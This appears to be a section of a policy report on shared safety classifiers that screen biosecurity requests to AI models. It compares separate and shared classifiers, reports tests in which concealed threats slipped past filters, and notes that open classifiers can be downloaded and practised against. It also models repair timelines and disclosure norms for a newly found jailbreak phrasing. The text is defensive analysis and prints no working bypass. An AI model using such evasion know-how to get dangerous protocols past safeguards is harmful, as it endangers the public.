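A start-up may have no virologist to write a taxonomy and no collection of dangerous requests to train a classifier on. Without a shared classifier, it would often have none, so the monoculture argument is much weaker for start-ups. If 200 start-ups rely on one free classifier, a jailbreak that beats it works at all of them, but without it an attacker would have to get past only the models' own refusals, which are often weak.

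Start-ups could share a safeguard's software and still write different rules for it. OpenAI has released a free classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, together with ROOST, a non-profit that builds shared safety tools. The developer writes the rules in ordinary language and the classifier applies them, so a company can change its rules without retraining the classifier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety*. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts the time needed at hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for, among others, developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.

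Good rules don't help much if the classifier can't recognise the biology. In LatchBio's test, gpt-oss-safeguard had a written biosecurity policy but still classified the request as harmless in 84% of the trials with concealed threats. Its recorded reasoning usually mentioned the policy and the idea of dual use. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, but it rejected so much legitimate research that a start-up selling to biologists would probably switch it off. The free general-purpose classifiers are hardly better than nothing against concealed threats, and they may give a small company unjustified confidence.

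A classifier built for biology might do better. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier built on a language model trained on biomedical papers. It scores each request and blocks those above 0.5. In its developers' own test, it reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.5% or less for all 32 models tested, without making them less useful for harmless requests. None of the 631 test prompts had appeared in its training data. The result is promising for small companies, because one inexpensive filter worked with many different models. But someone outside the team should test it on other material, such as LatchBio's concealed threats, before anyone depends on it.

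A start-up could download the shared classifier or use it on its maker's servers. If the classifier is open, an attacker can download it too and practise against it for weeks without any provider noticing. The largest developers therefore have good reason to keep their own private classifiers in front of their most capable models. A classifier that runs on its maker's servers is harder to study and easier to update, but the start-up would have to send its customers' unpublished research to another company, possibly a competitor. A non-profit operator would be easier to trust with that research.

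### Repairing a newly found weakness

Suppose an outside tester finds a phrasing that gets a dangerous protocol past one provider's classifier, and four other providers have equally capable models. What happens next depends on whether the five providers use separate classifiers or share one.

| | Five separate classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (day 0) | The phrasing works at three providers | The phrasing works at all five |
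| Notice | The tester tells five companies | The tester tells one maintainer, which tells the providers |
| Repair ready | Days 4, 7 and 15 | Day 4 |
| Staged release | Each company tries its repair on a few users for two days | One provider installs it on day 4, two more on day 6, the last two on day 8 |
| Weakness closed | Days 6, 9 and 17 | Days 4, 6, 6, 8 and 8 |
| Time with a way in somewhere | 17 days | 8 days |
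| Total exposure of all providers | 32 days | 32 days |

The total is the same, so a person who stays with one randomly chosen provider can use the weakness for an average of 6.4 days under either arrangement. A person who switches providers can use it until the slowest company has repaired it, which takes more than twice as long with separate classifiers.

With separate classifiers, much depends on whether a tester who finds a weakness in one company's classifier warns all five companies or only that one. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that testers disclose a specific weakness only to those who can act on it, such as the developer or a national security agency. Others may get the details once the developer has fixed the weakness or after a set time, such as 12 months. Until then, a trusted network may be told that some model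 has a weakness, but not which model or how to exploit it. A rival provider couldn't check its own classifier with that information alone. The tester should therefore treat every company whose model might have the same weakness as one that can act on it, and share the full details with each privately.

No reliable channel for this exists yet. SecureBio reports that, with Anthropic's Fable, people passed on their doubts about the safeguards informally and government officials improvised a response.

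The shared classifier loses its advantage if all five providers have to approve each change. If a repair were ready on day 20 instead of day 4, a user who switches between providers could get past the safeguard for 24 days. The maintainer should therefore be able to issue an urgent repair without a vote.

Staging also leaves the last two providers exposed for four days longer than necessary, which they accept to avoid installing a faulty update everywhere at once. How long they should wait depends on the fault they fear. A repair that adds refusals may block legitimate work, but that is easy to reverse. A retrained classifier may also start to miss requests that the old one caught. Providers can guard against that by running both versions for a while and blocking whatever either one blocks, though this increases over-refusal. If a change loosens the classifier, they should release it more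 slowly, because a mistake could let through an answer that nobody can take back.

If the affected providers refuse the whole topic until the fix arrives, a vaccine researcher can still use the two providers where the phrasing never worked. If all five shared a classifier, they might all refuse her questions on the topic for up to eight days.

Downloaded copies are the hardest to repair. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A start-up therefore won't lose its safeguard if the maker changes its mind, but the maker also can't force anyone to install a repair. A company that never installs the new version will still have any weakness it fixes. The maintainer could send urgent notices to users who sign up for them, and a hosting company could refuse to run versions with a known flaw.

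After the repair, the tester can write new prompts of the same kind and add them to the withheld part of the common test. A provider could reopen the weakness when it next retrains a classifier, and the new prompts would give it a chance to find out before an attacker does.
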